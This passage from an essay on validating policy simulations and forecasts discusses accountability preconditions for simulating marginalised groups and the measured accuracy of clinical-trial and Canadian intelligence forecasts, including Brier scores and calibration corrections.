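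They propose three preconditions. Policymakers shouldn't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, because the historical data may reflect past discrimination. Developers shouldn't simulate people without involving them in choosing the scenarios, checking the model and interpreting its output. And nobody should use a simulation without accountability. The public record should show who made each important choice, someone other than the party that ordered the simulation should control its validation, and affected people should have a formal way to contest it.

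The university project would not have met all of these conditions. The researchers who built the simulation checked it together with the team that wanted to use it. A specialist on the team noticed that it ignored disabled people, but disabled graduates might have noticed much more.

Luo and colleagues go too far in rejecting accuracy tests. Researchers can test some forecasts of an action's effects with randomised trials, and can check ordinary predictions against dated records. The objection is much stronger for a policy like the car charge, which a city introduces once, everywhere at the same time.

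A defender of simulations could reply that the council has to decide anyway and would otherwise rely on unaided human judgment. The university's usual method, also unvalidated, was a meeting with the police around a map. One official told Li and colleagues that the group would say where to send officers without working out how long they would take or how people would react.

People's forecasts can be very bad, particularly about their own projects. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that the researchers leading the trials gave them an average 72 percent chance of closing on time, but only 13 percent did. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.52, compared with 0.14 for the base rate. A council forecasting the success of its own charge could easily make the same mistake.

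The reply is a good argument for giving the model and the council's staff the same questions and scoring both, but a weak one against the preconditions. Residents should be able to find out who made a decision and challenge it even if the model forecasts better than the staff, and independent validation makes as much sense for the staff's forecasts as for the model's.

### How an intelligence unit kept score

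Some human forecasters have a good measured record. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. The average Brier score was 0.074, whereas always stating the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.24, and 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent.

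The analysts recorded a probability for each forecast on a nine-point scale as they wrote their reports. Their managers reviewed which statements counted as forecasts and made the final decision. This review mattered because only about 60 percent of the 3,881 judgments in the reports were plain predictions. The others were conditional forecasts or explanations of events.

Two experts from outside the division decided what had happened. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90 percent. About 20 percent of the forecasts with numbers were too ambiguous to settle clearly, although the analysts had tried to be specific. Leaving these out could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, so Mandel and Barnes also assigned them partial outcomes, and the score worsened only to 0.090.

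One outside judge may not be enough when claims are vague. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, an editorial, describes a study in which individual raters of the quality of American intelligence reports were unreliable, and a dependable rating required at least three. The raters were assessing reports rather than outcomes, but deciding whether "tensions rose" takes much the same kind of judgment.

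The Canadian forecasts were also underconfident, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this by making the probabilities more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90. They fitted and tested the correction on the same forecasts, and they advise other organisations to study their own records before copying it.

These results don't show that the analysts would beat a model, or even the political experts Tetlock studied. The analysts chose what to forecast, and some of their forecasts may have been easy, such as giving a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would launch an offensive war within six months. A fair comparison would use the same questions for all three.

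Few intelligence organisations could make that comparison. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes a National Academy of Sciences report that called for systematic tracking of American analysts' forecasts. IARPA responded with a forecasting competition. Yet Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that most intelligence organisations didn't track their accuracy and so didn't know how good their forecasts were.

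Even a good forecasting record may not help decision-makers if they don't see the probabilities. The Canadian unit kept numerical probabilities in its internal drafts but removed them from the finished reports, so ministers and officials read only phrases such as "very unlikely." Mandel and Irwin found that accuracy suffered substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of such phrases, and they recommend giving readers the numbers.
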